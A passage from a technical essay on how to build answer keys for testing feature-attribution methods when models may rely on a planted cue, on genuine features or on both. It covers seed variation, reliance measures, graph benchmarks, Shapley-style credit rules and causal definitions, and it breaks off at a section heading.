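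Another 18 networks accepted any string that began with an opening bracket, as their individual answers showed. They scored about 55%, which looks like an even mixture of the two rules, so an intermediate score doesn't prove partial reliance on the two features the experimenters had in mind.

In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) found that pretraining had the larger influence. They pretrained 278 small transformers on artificial statements about the locations of cities, changing only the seed, and then fine-tuned each one on a new task. The final pretraining losses were all within a 5% band, but accuracy ranged from 7% to 50% on questions that mixed cities from two regions, which the fine-tuning data never did. Only 15 models reached 30%. When they repeated the fine-tuning 14 times for seven of the pretrained models, the results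 changed little, except for models near the border between success and failure.

This experiment measured generalization, not reliance on a particular cue. But it suggests that the spread across many fine-tuning runs of a single pretrained model may understate the full variation.

There is less evidence from larger language models, because repeated runs are expensive. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) fine-tuned models with three seeds and measured human-like cognitive biases. Some biases were consistent across seeds, while others were near zero with one seed and much higher with another. Runs can also agree on one behaviour and differ on another. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three runs of one recipe on a model with 35 billion parameters produced reasoning in Greek every time, but the share of responses without the required answer line ranged from 3%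 to 41%.

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks, varying one source of randomness at a time. They compared attributions between networks that gave the same answer to the same input. On tabular data, varying the starting weights generally produced the least agreement about which features mattered most. On images, the effects of the different sources of randomness were more similar.

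These results come from attribution methods, so they can't serve as ground truth for testing those methods. When two equally accurate models produce different heat maps, the method may be unreliable, or it may be correctly showing that the models differ. Editing the inputs can distinguish between these explanations.

### A second rule in graph benchmarks

Architecture can also affect which of several sufficient features a model uses. *UNMASK* found that BERT used surface patterns associated with contradiction that RoBERTa did not use. A study of graph networks, which classify sets of linked nodes, shows that such differences can affect an answer key.

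Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, examined four artificial benchmarks in which small planted shapes determine the label. In the BA2Motif benchmark, each graph contains either a five-node "house" or a five-node ring, and the answer key marks the nodes of that shape. A house is a ring with one extra connection, so graphs with a house average 2.08 connections per node, while graphs with a ring average exactly 2. A model can classify every graph correctly by comparing this average with a threshold. The same kind of rule works in two of the other three benchmarks.

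Fontanesi and colleagues trained three architectures, all of which reached 100% test accuracy. They scored the attributions against the original key and against a new key that marks nodes with more than three connections. The table gives the AUROC for CAM, a heat-map method that adds up each node's contribution to the output. An AUROC of 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 is chance.

| Benchmark | Network | Original key | New key |
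|---|---|---|---|
| BA2grid | GESN | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| BA2grid | GIN | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| BA2grid | GC | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| BA2Motif | GESN | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| BA2Motif | GIN | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| BA2Motif | GC | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| GridHouse | GESN | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| GridHouse | GIN | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| GridHouse | GC | 0.95 | 0.90 |

GESN, a recursive network whose internal weights stay untrained, matches the new key perfectly in all three benchmarks. Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that it learned the average number of connections, and that the two convolutional networks, GIN and GC, favoured the intended rule. The conclusion about GESN is plausible, but the one about GIN and GC is weaker because GC fits the new key better on BA2Motif. With Integrated Gradients, GIN and GC also matched the new key perfectly on GridHouse, which the researchers attribute to gradients tending to favour well-connected nodes.

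They also inferred each network's rule from attributions, and they assessed only one selected model per architecture on each benchmark. A direct test would make the two rules disagree, for example by adding one connection outside the ring to give a BA2Motif ring graph the same average as a house graph. But the second rule exists as a matter of arithmetic, so these three datasets don't determine the correct attribution, and a method could score lower for describing GESN accurately.

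### When to expect little variation

Some preferences recur from run to run. Scimeca and colleagues' networks favoured colour when trained from ten random starting points. McCoy and colleagues' models were reasonably consistent in five of the six main categories of HANS. In the bracket experiment, all the one-layer transformers trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, learned the counting rule. Every LSTM, an older type of sequence network, tended towards the nesting rule.

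*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) also compared independently trained image models. Grouping images by a shared shortcut identified error-prone images for every model, although the exact images differed between models.

*PolyPythias* (2025), which repeated the pretraining of language models, found that accuracy was generally consistent, with only two outlier runs. Consistent accuracy is weak evidence of stable reliance, because McCoy and colleagues' 100 models also had consistent accuracy but generalized differently.

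These results suggest that variation will be small when a model can't be accurate without the cue, or when the cue is so much easier to learn that every run learns it early and gains little from learning anything else. It will also be small when the architecture or the training penalty strongly favours one rule. Variation is likely to be larger when the cue and the genuine features are about equally predictive and equally easy to learn. A pilot with a few seeds is still necessary, because these conditions are hard to judge in advance.

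### The full range of possible reliance

Even if every run relies on the cue, there may be equally accurate models that ignore it. Fisher and colleagues describe the full range with a measure called model class reliance. They start from the reliance of a single model f on a feature:

MR(f) = expected loss with the feature's value taken from another random example / expected loss with the original value.

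An MR(f) of 1 means the model doesn't rely on the feature, and an MR(f) of 2 means its loss doubles when the feature becomes uninformative. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest MR(f) in the Rashomon set.

Suppose a genuine-only model and a cue-only model are both 98% accurate on the star and circle photographs, and the loss is the error rate. Giving each photograph a random mark leaves the genuine-only model's error at 2%, so its reliance is 1. The cue-only model's error rises to 50%, so its reliance is 25. If the chosen type of model can express both rules, reliance ranges at least from 1 to 25, and the dataset alone is almost no guide to how much a particular model uses the mark.

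The ratio is awkward for very accurate models. At 99.9% accuracy, the cue-only model's reliance would be about 500. Fisher and colleagues also allow a difference instead of a ratio. For the models with 98% accuracy, the difference gives a range of at least 0 to 48 percentage points.

Label reassignment raises the lower end of the range. In the earlier example with r = 0.8, the accuracy bound implies that every model with at least 95% accuracy has a reliance of at least 15 points measured as a difference and at least 4 measured as a ratio, however it was trained.

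The spread across training runs indicates how much the next run is likely to differ. It depends on the training procedure and can be much narrower than the range of model class reliance, which covers every model in the class that meets the accuracy threshold. Scimeca and colleagues' networks relied most on colour in run after run, although a rule based only on shape would have been just as accurate on their matched pictures. Runs that meet the threshold always fall within the range, so their spread doesn't show how wide it is.

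For simple models, researchers can sometimes compute the range of reliance directly. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) lists every near-optimal tree and finds the lowest and highest reliance among them. Fisher and colleagues described computing the range for neural networks as an open problem. A practical substitute is to train two extreme models, one on photographs without marks and one on marks over empty scenery. If both are accurate on ordinary marked photographs, the range spans at least the interval between their reliance values.

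*Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) treats each good model as a point whose coordinates are its reliance on each feature. Experimenters can plot their own runs this way, with reliance on the cue on one axis and reliance on the genuine features on the other. Unlike separate ranges for the two, the plot shows which combinations occur.

Another common procedure is to remove the cue from the training data, train again and compare the two accuracies. Fisher and colleagues point out that this involves two models and does not measure either one's reliance. A model retrained on unmarked photographs might reach 98% by recognising the animals, even if the original model's predictions did not depend on them at all.

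### Ten runs with a misleading average

Suppose experimenters train ten classifiers on watermarked photographs of dogs and cats. Five become cue-only and five become genuine-only. The table gives their accuracies in percent.

| Models | Both intact | Cue removed | Genuine features removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five cue-only | 98 | 50 | 98 | 50 |
| Five genuine-only | 98 | 98 | 50 | 50 |
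| Average of the ten | 98 | 74 | 74 | 50 |

The averages are identical to those of the invented model with partial reliance, although none of the ten models uses both features. The removal drop is 48 points for five of the models and 0 for the other five. Reporting it as a mean of 24 points with a standard error of 8 would mislead readers further, because it suggests an imprecise measurement of a moderate effect.

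The averaged answer key then gives the less accurate attribution method the better score. Suppose the correct attribution share of the watermark is 100% in a cue-only model and 0% in a genuine-only model. Method A gives the watermark 95% in the cue-only models and 5% in the genuine-only models. Method B gives it 50% in all ten models. Against each model's own key, A is off by 5 points and B by 50. Against an average key of 50%, A is off by 45 points and B has no error.

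D'Amour and colleagues recommend applying the result of a shortcut test only to the individual trained model tested, not to its architecture or learning algorithm. The correct attribution is also specific to each trained model, so each needs its own answer key, based on its measured reliance.

With separate keys, the split between runs is useful. The five genuine-only models have the same architecture and training data as the cue-only models but don't rely on the watermark, so they can expose a method that highlights it merely because it is conspicuous.

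### How to plan and report the runs

1. Keep the data fixed and vary the seed. It is best to control the starting weights and the data order separately and to try several combinations. Yang and Park found that a good run depended on the combination: its starting weights did not reliably do well with other data orders, nor its data order with other starting weights. If the models start from a pretrained network, use more than one pretraining seed where possible.
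2. Keep the seed fixed and vary the data, by drawing new training sets and, where the design involves chance, by reassigning labels or cues. Set aside one group of test pictures that no run trains on, so that every model faces the same test.
3. Choose a minimum accuracy in advance, and report how many runs fall below it. Quietly dropping failed runs can hide a kind of reliance that is harder to learn.
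4. Test every remaining model on the same set of edited pictures.
5. Report each model's removal drop and cue-only gain, preferably as points on a plot, and label the points by seed and data split. A mean and a standard deviation can accompany the plot but can't replace it.
6. Work out the correct attribution for each model before running the attribution methods.

Some of the spread between models will be noise from the test pictures. Researchers can check for this by measuring every model on two separate halves of the test set and seeing whether the same models rely heavily on the cue in both. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) made a similar comparison for robustness, meaning a model's guaranteed resistance to small changes in its input. The correlation across seeds between two test sets was at least 0.966 for handwritten digits but as low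 as 0.31 for images of frost on Mars, where a model that looked unusually robust on one set was often ordinary on the other.

D'Amour and colleagues use a permutation test for the same purpose. Ten skin-disease classifiers varied more in accuracy on some skin types than they did overall. The researchers shuffled the skin-type labels to see how much the classifiers' accuracy would vary by chance on groups of the same size. Chance could easily explain the variation for one skin type with 437 pictures (p = 0.29), but was a less likely explanation for another with 798 (p = 0.03). The researchers treat these results as exploratory.

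### How many runs are enough

If a share p of training runs would produce a second kind of reliance, the chance that none of n runs produces it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows how many runs are needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

| Share of runs with the second kind | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |

Three runs, a common number in published work, are too few to rule out an even split between cue-only and genuine-only models, because all three would agree a quarter of the time under such a split. Ten agreeing runs are much better evidence, but at 95% confidence, up to 26% of runs could still differ. About 5% of Yang and Park's 278 models were successful, and at that rate ten runs would have produced no successful model more than half the time.

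Estimating the proportion of each kind of model takes more runs than detecting that two kinds exist. If five of ten runs are cue-only, the 95% interval for the true share is 19% to 81%. Estimates of spread are also rough. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) calls three seeds the minimum for separating sources of variance and warns that the resulting shares are imprecise. For normally distributed values, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation is about half to six times the estimate with three runs, and 0.7 to 1.8 times with ten. These standard deviation intervals don't apply when the models fall into two distinct kinds, which is another reason to plot every run.

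For the small networks in most planted-cue tests, ten seeds on one dataset and a few on each of several other data splits are a reasonable start. If the models fall into groups that rely on the cue differently, experimenters should train more until they have several in each group. When they can train only one or two models, as with large language models, they can still test an attribution method on those particular models. More test examples will make that result more precise, but experimenters still won't know what another run would have learned.

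## Deciding what a correct attribution is when either feature would suffice

Each trained model needs its own answer key, but measuring the model's reliance does not determine what goes in the key. If the watermark and the dog are each enough for the model to answer "dog", several reasonable definitions of a correct attribution give the watermark different scores.

### Three functions, one attribution

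Let x₁ be 1 if a picture has a watermark and 0 if not, and let x₂ be the same for a dog. Consider three models with these outputs:

- redundant: f = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂
- joint: f = x₁x₂
- additive: f = (x₁ + x₂)/2

The first formula computes "or" arithmetically, and the second computes "and". All three models output 1 for a marked dog, (1, 1), and 0 for the baseline, (0, 0), so an attribution method has to explain the same rise from 0 to 1 in each case.

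For the redundant function, the gradient for the watermark is 1 − x₂, which is 0 at (1, 1). Occlusion replaces one feature with its baseline value and measures how far the output drops. For the watermark, the drop is f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) = 1 − 1 = 0. The dog also gets 0 from both methods, because the function is symmetric in the two features.

Integrated gradients follows the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), on which both inputs equal α, and averages the gradient along the way:

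∫₀¹ (1 − α) dα = 1/2.

The gradient is 1 at the start of the line, where neither feature is present, and falls to 0 by the end. The Shapley value averages the watermark's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added. The watermark contributes 1 if it is added first and 0 if it is added after the dog, so its Shapley value is also 1/2.

The table gives the score of each feature under all three functions.

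| Function | Gradient | Occlusion | Integrated gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Joint | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Additive | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A heat map that gives each feature one half is consistent with redundant, joint or additive use. The gradient and occlusion distinguish the three functions, but they give both features zero for the redundant function, as they do for a function that ignores both inputs.

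### Four standards for the answer key

The removal drop measures whether the model needs the cue (necessity), and the cue-only gain measures whether the cue is enough by itself (sufficiency).

The Shapley value divides credit equally between two features when either would suffice. With only two features, the cue's Shapley value is the average of the drop from removing the cue while the genuine feature remains and the gain from adding the cue when neither feature is present.

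The last standard, from *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (Catav, Ernst and colleagues, 2020), gives full credit to each of two duplicates. It scores a feature by the largest improvement the feature makes when added to any set of the other features. With two features, that score is the larger of the drop and the gain.

Applied to the cue in the five invented models, whose accuracies run from 50 to 98, the standards give these scores in percentage points:

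| Invented model | Necessity | Sufficiency | Equal division | Full credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-only | 48 | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Genuine-only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Redundant | 0 | 48 | 24 | 48 |
| Joint | 48 | 0 | 24 | 48 |

The standards agree on the first three models, whose interaction is zero, and disagree on the other two. With two features, equal division is the same average as the main effect in the ship experiments, so it too distinguishes partial, redundant and joint reliance only when reported with the interaction. Full credit cannot distinguish between cue-only, redundant and joint reliance.

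These criteria can give very different values in trained networks. In Wolnitza and Dellen's networks with 100 hidden units, the dots are worth 11 points under necessity, 27.5 under equal division, and 44 under both sufficiency and full credit.

### Necessity and unique information

Necessity matters in practice because it concerns what would happen if someone removed the watermark. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) bases its framework on a similar idea. Its central axiom is that a feature has zero importance exactly when it provides no information about the outcome beyond what the other features provide.

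They support it with a simple case in which an outcome depends on only one of two features, but the features have a correlation of 0.6. SAGE, a method that applies Shapley values to a whole dataset, gives both some importance. For a scientist looking for the genes behind a disease, the feature that doesn't affect the outcome would be a false discovery.

The axiom works poorly when features are redundant. In the star and circle photographs, the star and the dog each add no information about the label once the other is known, so both would get an attribution of zero. Reyero Lobo and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that no feature is an exact function of the others, and they suggest filtering out repeated features or choosing one to represent the group. That is sensible for height in centimetres and height in inches, but in a planted-cue test it would mean choosing between the mark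 and the animal in advance, when the purpose of the test is to find out which one the model uses.

The axiom is about data, but experimenters can apply it to a model by replacing the outcome with the model's answer. The result then depends on which pictures they include. Suppose the model answers "dog" if there is a watermark or a dog. On ordinary pictures, where the two always go together, neither provides unique information about the answer. If the test set also contains marked cats and unmarked dogs, both provide unique information, because each decides the answer when the other is absent. A feature's necessity can therefore be zero on one set of pictures and above zero on another.

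Reyero Lobo and colleagues accept that the right treatment of overlapping features depends on the purpose. For example, the number of rooms in a house and its floor area carry much of the same information about its price. Someone interested in each feature's unique contribution would give both little importance, while someone looking for useful predictors would not.

Sufficiency identifies both features of a redundant model but misses features that are useful only together. If the label depends on whether the mark and the animal match, neither feature is useful alone, so both get a sufficiency score of zero even though the model needs both. Sufficiency can also credit a feature that played no part in the answer, a problem that philosophers of causation have studied at length.

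### Dividing the credit or giving it twice

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four conditions: the scores add up to the total, features that contribute equally get equal scores, a feature that never contributes gets zero, and a feature's score in a sum of two games is the sum of its scores in each. The first condition suits a heat map, because shares of attribution need a fixed total.

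The drawback is that a feature's score depends on how many others carry the same information. Catav and colleagues give an example with three random binary features and an outcome that is 1 when f₁ is 1 and at least one of f₂ and f₃ is 1. When the Shapley values are based on information about the outcome, f₁ gets 0.65 and the other two get 0.15 each. If three extra copies of f₁ are added to the dataset, each of the four copies gets 0.15, while f₂ and f₃ rise to 0.18. f₁ therefore drops from first to last, although its four copies still total about 0.6.

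The watermark's credit can also depend on what experimenters count as a feature. Suppose the redundant model can recognise a dog from either its head or its body. If the whole dog counts as one feature, the watermark gets 24 points. Counting the head and body separately makes three sufficient features with 16 points each, so the watermark loses a third of its credit even though the model has not changed.

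Full credit avoids this. Catav and colleagues derive it from three conditions. A feature's importance must be at least as large as the loss from removing it from the full set of features. Removing other features must never raise its importance. Its importance must also be the smallest value that meets the first two conditions.

These conditions make a feature's importance equal the largest improvement it brings to any set of other features. Suppose only the feature and one such set are kept. By the first condition, the feature is worth at least what it adds to that set. By the second, it was worth at least as much before the rest were discarded. This holds for every set, so the importance cannot be lower than the largest improvement, and the third condition rules out anything higher. In the three-feature example, f₁ gets 0.75 and the others get 0.25 each, however many copies of f₁ there are.

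With full credit, however, the scores no longer sum to the total gain in accuracy. In the redundant model, the watermark and the dog get 48 points each, although together they raise accuracy by only 48 points. Anyone who reads the scores as shares of the total will overstate both features' contributions.

Catav and colleagues also designed their score to explain data rather than models. They compare a scientist, who finds two genes with identical activity equally interesting, with an engineer, who wants to know which gene a particular model uses. Their formula uses the best possible predictor for each set of features, so in the star and circle dataset it would give the mark full credit even if the trained model ignored the mark. An answer key must instead use one trained model's accuracies on edited pictures, as the table of invented models does.

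That substitution weakens the mathematics because the uniqueness proof assumes that adding a feature never lowers performance, which is true of the best possible predictor but not of a fixed model. Park and colleagues' classifiers, for example, became more accurate when the researchers removed an uninformative texture. Taking the larger of two noisy estimates also biases the result upward. If the true drop and the true gain are both 24 points, and each is estimated independently with a standard error of 2, the larger estimate will average about 25.

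Janssen, Guan and Robeva (2023), in *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance*, list further problems with the score. It needs a separate model for every set of features, it can underrate correlated features that work in combination, and it can credit a feature that is unrelated to the outcome. Their alternative removes from the other features everything that depends on the feature of interest, then measures what that feature adds. If a mark always matches the animal, this also removes the information about the animal, so the mark gets credit for everything it can predict alone. If the mark and the animal are independent and only their combination matters, nothing needs to be removed, and the mark gets credit for what it contributes in combination with the animal.

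### Conditions that cannot all hold

Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach (2022), in *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance*, prove that some natural expectations about importance scores contradict each other. One is that a feature's importance over a whole dataset should equal the average of its importance in each case. Full credit cannot satisfy this expectation, because the maximum of two averages can differ from the average of two maximums.

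The model that treats half of its photographs redundantly and half jointly shows the conflict. The cue's full credit is 48 points in each half but only 24 over the whole test set, where the drop and the gain are both 24. Equal division gives 24 whether it is calculated for each half or for the whole set. Experimenters who use full credit should therefore calculate it separately for each group of photographs that the model treats alike.

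Harel and colleagues' second theorem shows that the Shapley conditions are incompatible with requiring every feature to be as important to a perfectly predicting model as it is in the data, unless every feature is worthless.

The cue-only and genuine-only models illustrate the argument informally. Suppose both are perfectly accurate. The animal contributes nothing to the cue-only model, so its importance there is zero, and the mark's importance in the genuine-only model is zero for the same reason. If both models' scores must match those of the dataset, both features have zero importance in the dataset, yet the scores must add up to the whole gain in accuracy. These expectations cannot all hold, and for planted-cue tests the obvious one to drop is that the dataset determines a feature's importance in a model trained on it.

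These theorems show that no single score can serve every purpose people have wanted it to, but they do not show that any of the four standards is wrong. Two scores may therefore disagree without either being in error.

### Two rocks and one bottle

Philosophers of causation call the redundant case overdetermination, which means that an outcome has several causes, each of which would have been enough alone. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at once. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown. Under the "but-for" test, a cause is something without which the outcome would not have happened, so neither throw counts as a cause of the bottle breaking.

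Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that research that explains a network by disabling its internal parts one at a time systematically misses redundant causes. If two neurons each push a later neuron close to its limit, disabling either one changes little, and the researcher may conclude that neither matters.

Testing every combination of parts would solve the problem but is impossible in a large network. Mueller suggests searching for sets of parts step by step, and also switching parts on where they are normally off. Planted-cue tests that show the mark on scenery without an animal already do the equivalent of switching a part on.

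This problem may not be common. Mueller points out that nobody has yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination between the parts of a large language model, and that the effects of several causes often add up, so that disabling one makes a measurable difference. The raw scores in Kirichenko and colleagues' Waterbirds results followed this additive pattern.

Preemption is a related case. If Suzy's rock reaches the bottle first, most people would say that only she broke it, even though Billy's rock would have broken it without her throw. Mueller expects single interventions to find the active cause and miss the backup. That holds when the backup only partly compensates for removing the active cause. If it compensates completely, removing either one alone doesn't change the outcome.

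A model that answers "dog" if there is a watermark or a dog is a case of overdetermination. If it instead uses the watermark when there is one and the animal otherwise, that is preemption. A heat map should leave the animal blank only under preemption, but both rules have the same accuracies as the redundant model, so they get the same scores under all four standards.

Replacing missing features with their opposites, instead of deleting them, can distinguish the rule "mark if present, otherwise animal" from the "or" rule. Suppose the features of a dog with a star are replaced with those of a cat with a circle. Under the first rule, restoring the star changes the answer to "dog" whichever animal is present, and restoring the dog changes nothing, so the Shapley values are 1 for the star and 0 for the dog. In the watermark version of the "or" rule, the opposite of a marked dog is an unmarked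 cat, and the watermark and the dog still get one half each. When a model looks redundant, experimenters should therefore also calculate its scores from the conflict pictures.

### Halpern and Pearl's definition of a cause

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a formal definition of actual causation that handles cases the but-for test gets wrong. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, sets out Halpern's latest version. A set of variables is a cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

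1. The outcome actually happened.
2. Changing the variables in the set, while holding some others at the values they actually had, would have prevented the outcome.
3. No smaller set would do.

By this definition, what causes the answer "dog" for a watermarked image of a dog depends on the model's rule. Under the "or" rule, changing only the watermark or only the dog does not change the answer, but changing both does. The cause is therefore the pair, and each feature is part of it. Under the "and" rule, changing either feature changes the answer, so each is a cause by itself. The definition thus distinguishes two cases to which the Shapley value gives identical scores, and it always identifies a cause for the redundant model's answer.

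It can also handle preemption if the description of the model includes an intermediate step. Suppose one variable records whether the model used the animal, and the model didn't use it because it had already detected a star. If we hold that variable at "not used" and remove the star, the model has no basis for answering "dog", so the star alone is the cause. Experimenters can supply such a variable for a network whose weights they set by hand, but a trained network may have no clear counterpart to it.

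Dyrkolbotn objects that the verdict can depend on alternatives that never happened. Suppose Jane gives Bob half of a lethal dose of poison, Julie gives him a whole one, and he dies. If Julie could have given him nothing, she alone is the cause, because without her dose he would have lived. If her only alternative was half a dose, that half and Jane's would still have killed him, so Jane and Julie are jointly the cause. Jane does the same thing in both cases, and earlier versions of the definition count her as a cause in both.

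In a planted-cue test, the alternatives are the edits experimenters can make. Suppose a model follows the rule "mark if present, otherwise animal" with no intermediate variable. The cause is the star and the animal together if experimenters can only delete the star, but the star alone if they can also replace it with a circle. An answer key based on this definition must therefore list the edits it allows. The definition also determines only whether each feature is part of the cause, not how much it contributes, so a tester can use it to decide which regions a heat map may highlight but not how to divide the score between them.

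### Half a house is enough

Researchers who test explanations of graph networks ran into the same difficulty. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes GNNExplainer as the first explanation method made specifically for these networks. GNNExplainer came with artificial benchmarks similar to those that Fontanesi and colleagues examined. In *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, Faber and colleagues (2021) criticised the use of planted patterns as answer keys. One pitfall they identified is redundant evidence. A graph may contain more evidence than the network needs, so a correct explanation can look wrong when the tester compares it with the whole pattern.

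Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) using BA-Shapes, a dataset with 80 five-node "houses" attached to a larger graph. The network must classify each node as the top of a house, a shoulder, a bottom corner, or outside any house. For shoulder nodes, the complete house led to the right prediction in nearly all cases, but so did the roof triangle alone and the square beneath it alone.

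A house has six connections and its roof has three. If the network needs only the roof, an explanation that marks exactly the roof finds half of the answer key. When Himmelhuber and colleagues limited GNNExplainer to six connections, it found 51% of the key for shoulder nodes. This could mean that the method is poor, that the network needs only part of the house, or both. When the network was given only GNNExplainer's final explanation, its prediction changed in 19% of cases on this dataset, which is separate evidence of real failures.

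One proposal is to choose the answer key after training. The tester shows the network several candidate patterns around a node, measures how accurate and how certain its predictions are, and takes the best candidate as the correct explanation. This is a clear improvement because it ties the key to the model. But the procedure tests for sufficiency and accepts only one candidate. If the roof and the square each suffice and the key contains the roof, a method that correctly marks the square loses credit.

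Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, allow several correct explanations. They compare a method's output with each one using the Jaccard index, the number of elements in both sets divided by the number in either, and keep the highest score. Marking only the roof scores 3/6 = 0.5 if the whole house is the only valid explanation, but 1 if the roof alone is also valid.

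This is fair to a method that finds one of several sufficient patterns, if the list is right for the model. If the list includes both the watermark and the dog, a heat map that highlights only the dog gets a perfect score even when the model uses only the watermark. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a trained network may have learned just one of the possible reasons, or a different one. Their example of several valid explanations, from the molecule dataset MUTAG, also shows how a list can be wrong. One accepted explanation for a harmful molecule there is a nitro group, NO₂, but *DT+GNN* (2022) reports that all the molecules in the dataset have this group, so its presence cannot separate the classes.

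Another remedy is to generate data with only one correct explanation. Agarwal and colleagues' generator labels each node by the number of planted patterns next to it, so the network has to count them. But it also attaches a list of 11 numbers to each node, and in the standard version 4 of them are correlated with the label, so a network could get part of its accuracy from those 4. The explanation is unique within the graph's structure, but the network may not rely on the structure alone.

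Directly interpretable models confirm that networks may use less than the planted pattern. The model in *DT+GNN*, which ends in decision trees, learned to recognise houses and treated rings as "not houses". An answer key that marks the ring is therefore wrong for half the classes, much as one that marks only visible watermarks is wrong for cats without a watermark.

*GNNInterpreter* (2022) uses no answer key. It generates a typical graph for each class and accepts the graph if the network assigns it to that class with a score close to 1. This again tests sufficiency, so a backup feature that the network rarely uses would also pass.

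*GInX-Eval* (2023) instead checks whether the network needs the supposedly correct connections. Removing them lowered its performance considerably, while removing only the other connections did not. On all but one of the datasets tested, however, removing random connections lowered performance about as much as removing the correct ones. The paper attributes this partly to the random choice including some of the correct connections. That may be so, but a large drop is still weak evidence for a particular answer key unless random removals cause a smaller one.

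### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a user can infer from an attribution how a model would respond to a change in a feature. Its main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on that feature's own function.

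In the one-feature case of the proof, completeness forces the attribution to equal the model's output at the example minus its average output over the baseline. Raising or lowering the output far from the example changes that average, so the attribution can take any value while the model's behaviour near the example stays the same. Linearity extends the construction to models with many features.

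Now suppose someone looks only at a watermark's attribution and decides whether the model's output is sensitive to small changes in the watermark. Let sensitivity be the chance of correctly detecting a sensitive model, and specificity the chance of correctly clearing an insensitive one, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin does equally well. The result holds only if the baseline extends beyond the neighbourhood of the example and the type of model is flexible enough to behave differently in different parts of the input space, as ordinary neural networks are.

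The theorem therefore rules out any general guarantee that a SHAP or integrated-gradients score of zero means the model does not react to a feature, or that a large score means it does. The functions at the start of this section show that Shapley values also don't determine the effect of removing a feature. Their Shapley values are all one half, but removing the watermark lowers the output by 0, 1 or 1/2, depending on the function.

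The theorem does not show that Shapley values divide credit wrongly, and it does not apply to linear models, where the usual methods recover the model's behaviour. The gradient passes the same kind of test if the changes are small enough. Because the guarantee has to hold for every model of a flexible type, a user who knows more about how the model was produced might still do better than chance.

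Bilodeau and colleagues looked for such an advantage in trained networks. Using eight standard datasets and ten networks for each, they changed single features by up to 10% of their range and checked whether attributions predicted the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost all cases. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did so on images. The image result applies only partly to watermarks, because each feature was a single pixel, whereas a watermark covers many pixels that change together.

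They recommend testing the model directly. If the output can change no more steeply than a limit L, n random tests within a distance δ detect an effect of size ε with probability at least 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ. For L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five tests of one feature give 92%. The number of tests needed grows quickly with the number of features, to roughly 20,000 for a watermark of ten pixels. Planted-cue experiments avoid most of these tests because the experimenters know which change they care about. Running the model once with the watermark and once without it shows whether the watermark changes the output for that picture.

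### Which standard answers which question

Testers should choose the standard before they see any scores, based on what the user of a heat map wants to know.

| Question about the cue | Standard | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Would the model do worse without it? | Necessity | Removal drop |
| Could it produce the answer alone? | Sufficiency | Cue-only gain |
| How much of the total should it get? | Equal division | Average of drop and gain, with the interaction |
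| Does it matter in any context? | Full credit | Larger of drop and gain |
| Did it produce this answer, or was it a backup? | Actual cause | Conflict pictures, or known internal steps |

Someone deciding whether it is safe to delete watermarks from a hospital's X-rays needs an attribution that credits the watermark only if removing it changes the prediction. Someone searching for every cue that could mislead the model needs one that gives full credit to each sufficient feature, because a redundant watermark does no harm until it appears on the wrong picture. Dividing credit equally is the natural standard for a method meant to compute Shapley values, but a poor one for occlusion, which would fail the test on a redundant model for correctly showing that removing one feature changes nothing.

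The choice of standard affects a feature's share of the attribution less than the amount it receives. In the redundant model, sufficiency, equal division and full credit give the watermark 48, 24 and 48 points, but they give the dog the same, so the watermark's share is 50% each time. Necessity gives both features zero, which leaves the share undefined. In Wolnitza and Dellen's networks, the dots' score ranges from 11 to 44 points depending on the standard, but their share ranges only from 37 to 46%. Preemption, in which the mark overrides the animal, is an exception because the mark's share is 50% when experimenters delete features and 100% when they contradict them. For an ordinary marked picture, 100% is the better reference answer.

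## Scoring attribution methods when reliance is mixed

After measuring each model's reliance and choosing a standard for correct credit, testers need a rule for turning heat maps into scores. One rule keeps only the models that rely on the cue alone. Others accept a range of attribution shares, or any set of features that is sufficient for the answer. Testers can also use differences between models, either by correlating attribution with measured reliance across many models or by comparing two models' heat maps for the same picture.

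### Keeping only the models that pass a reliance check

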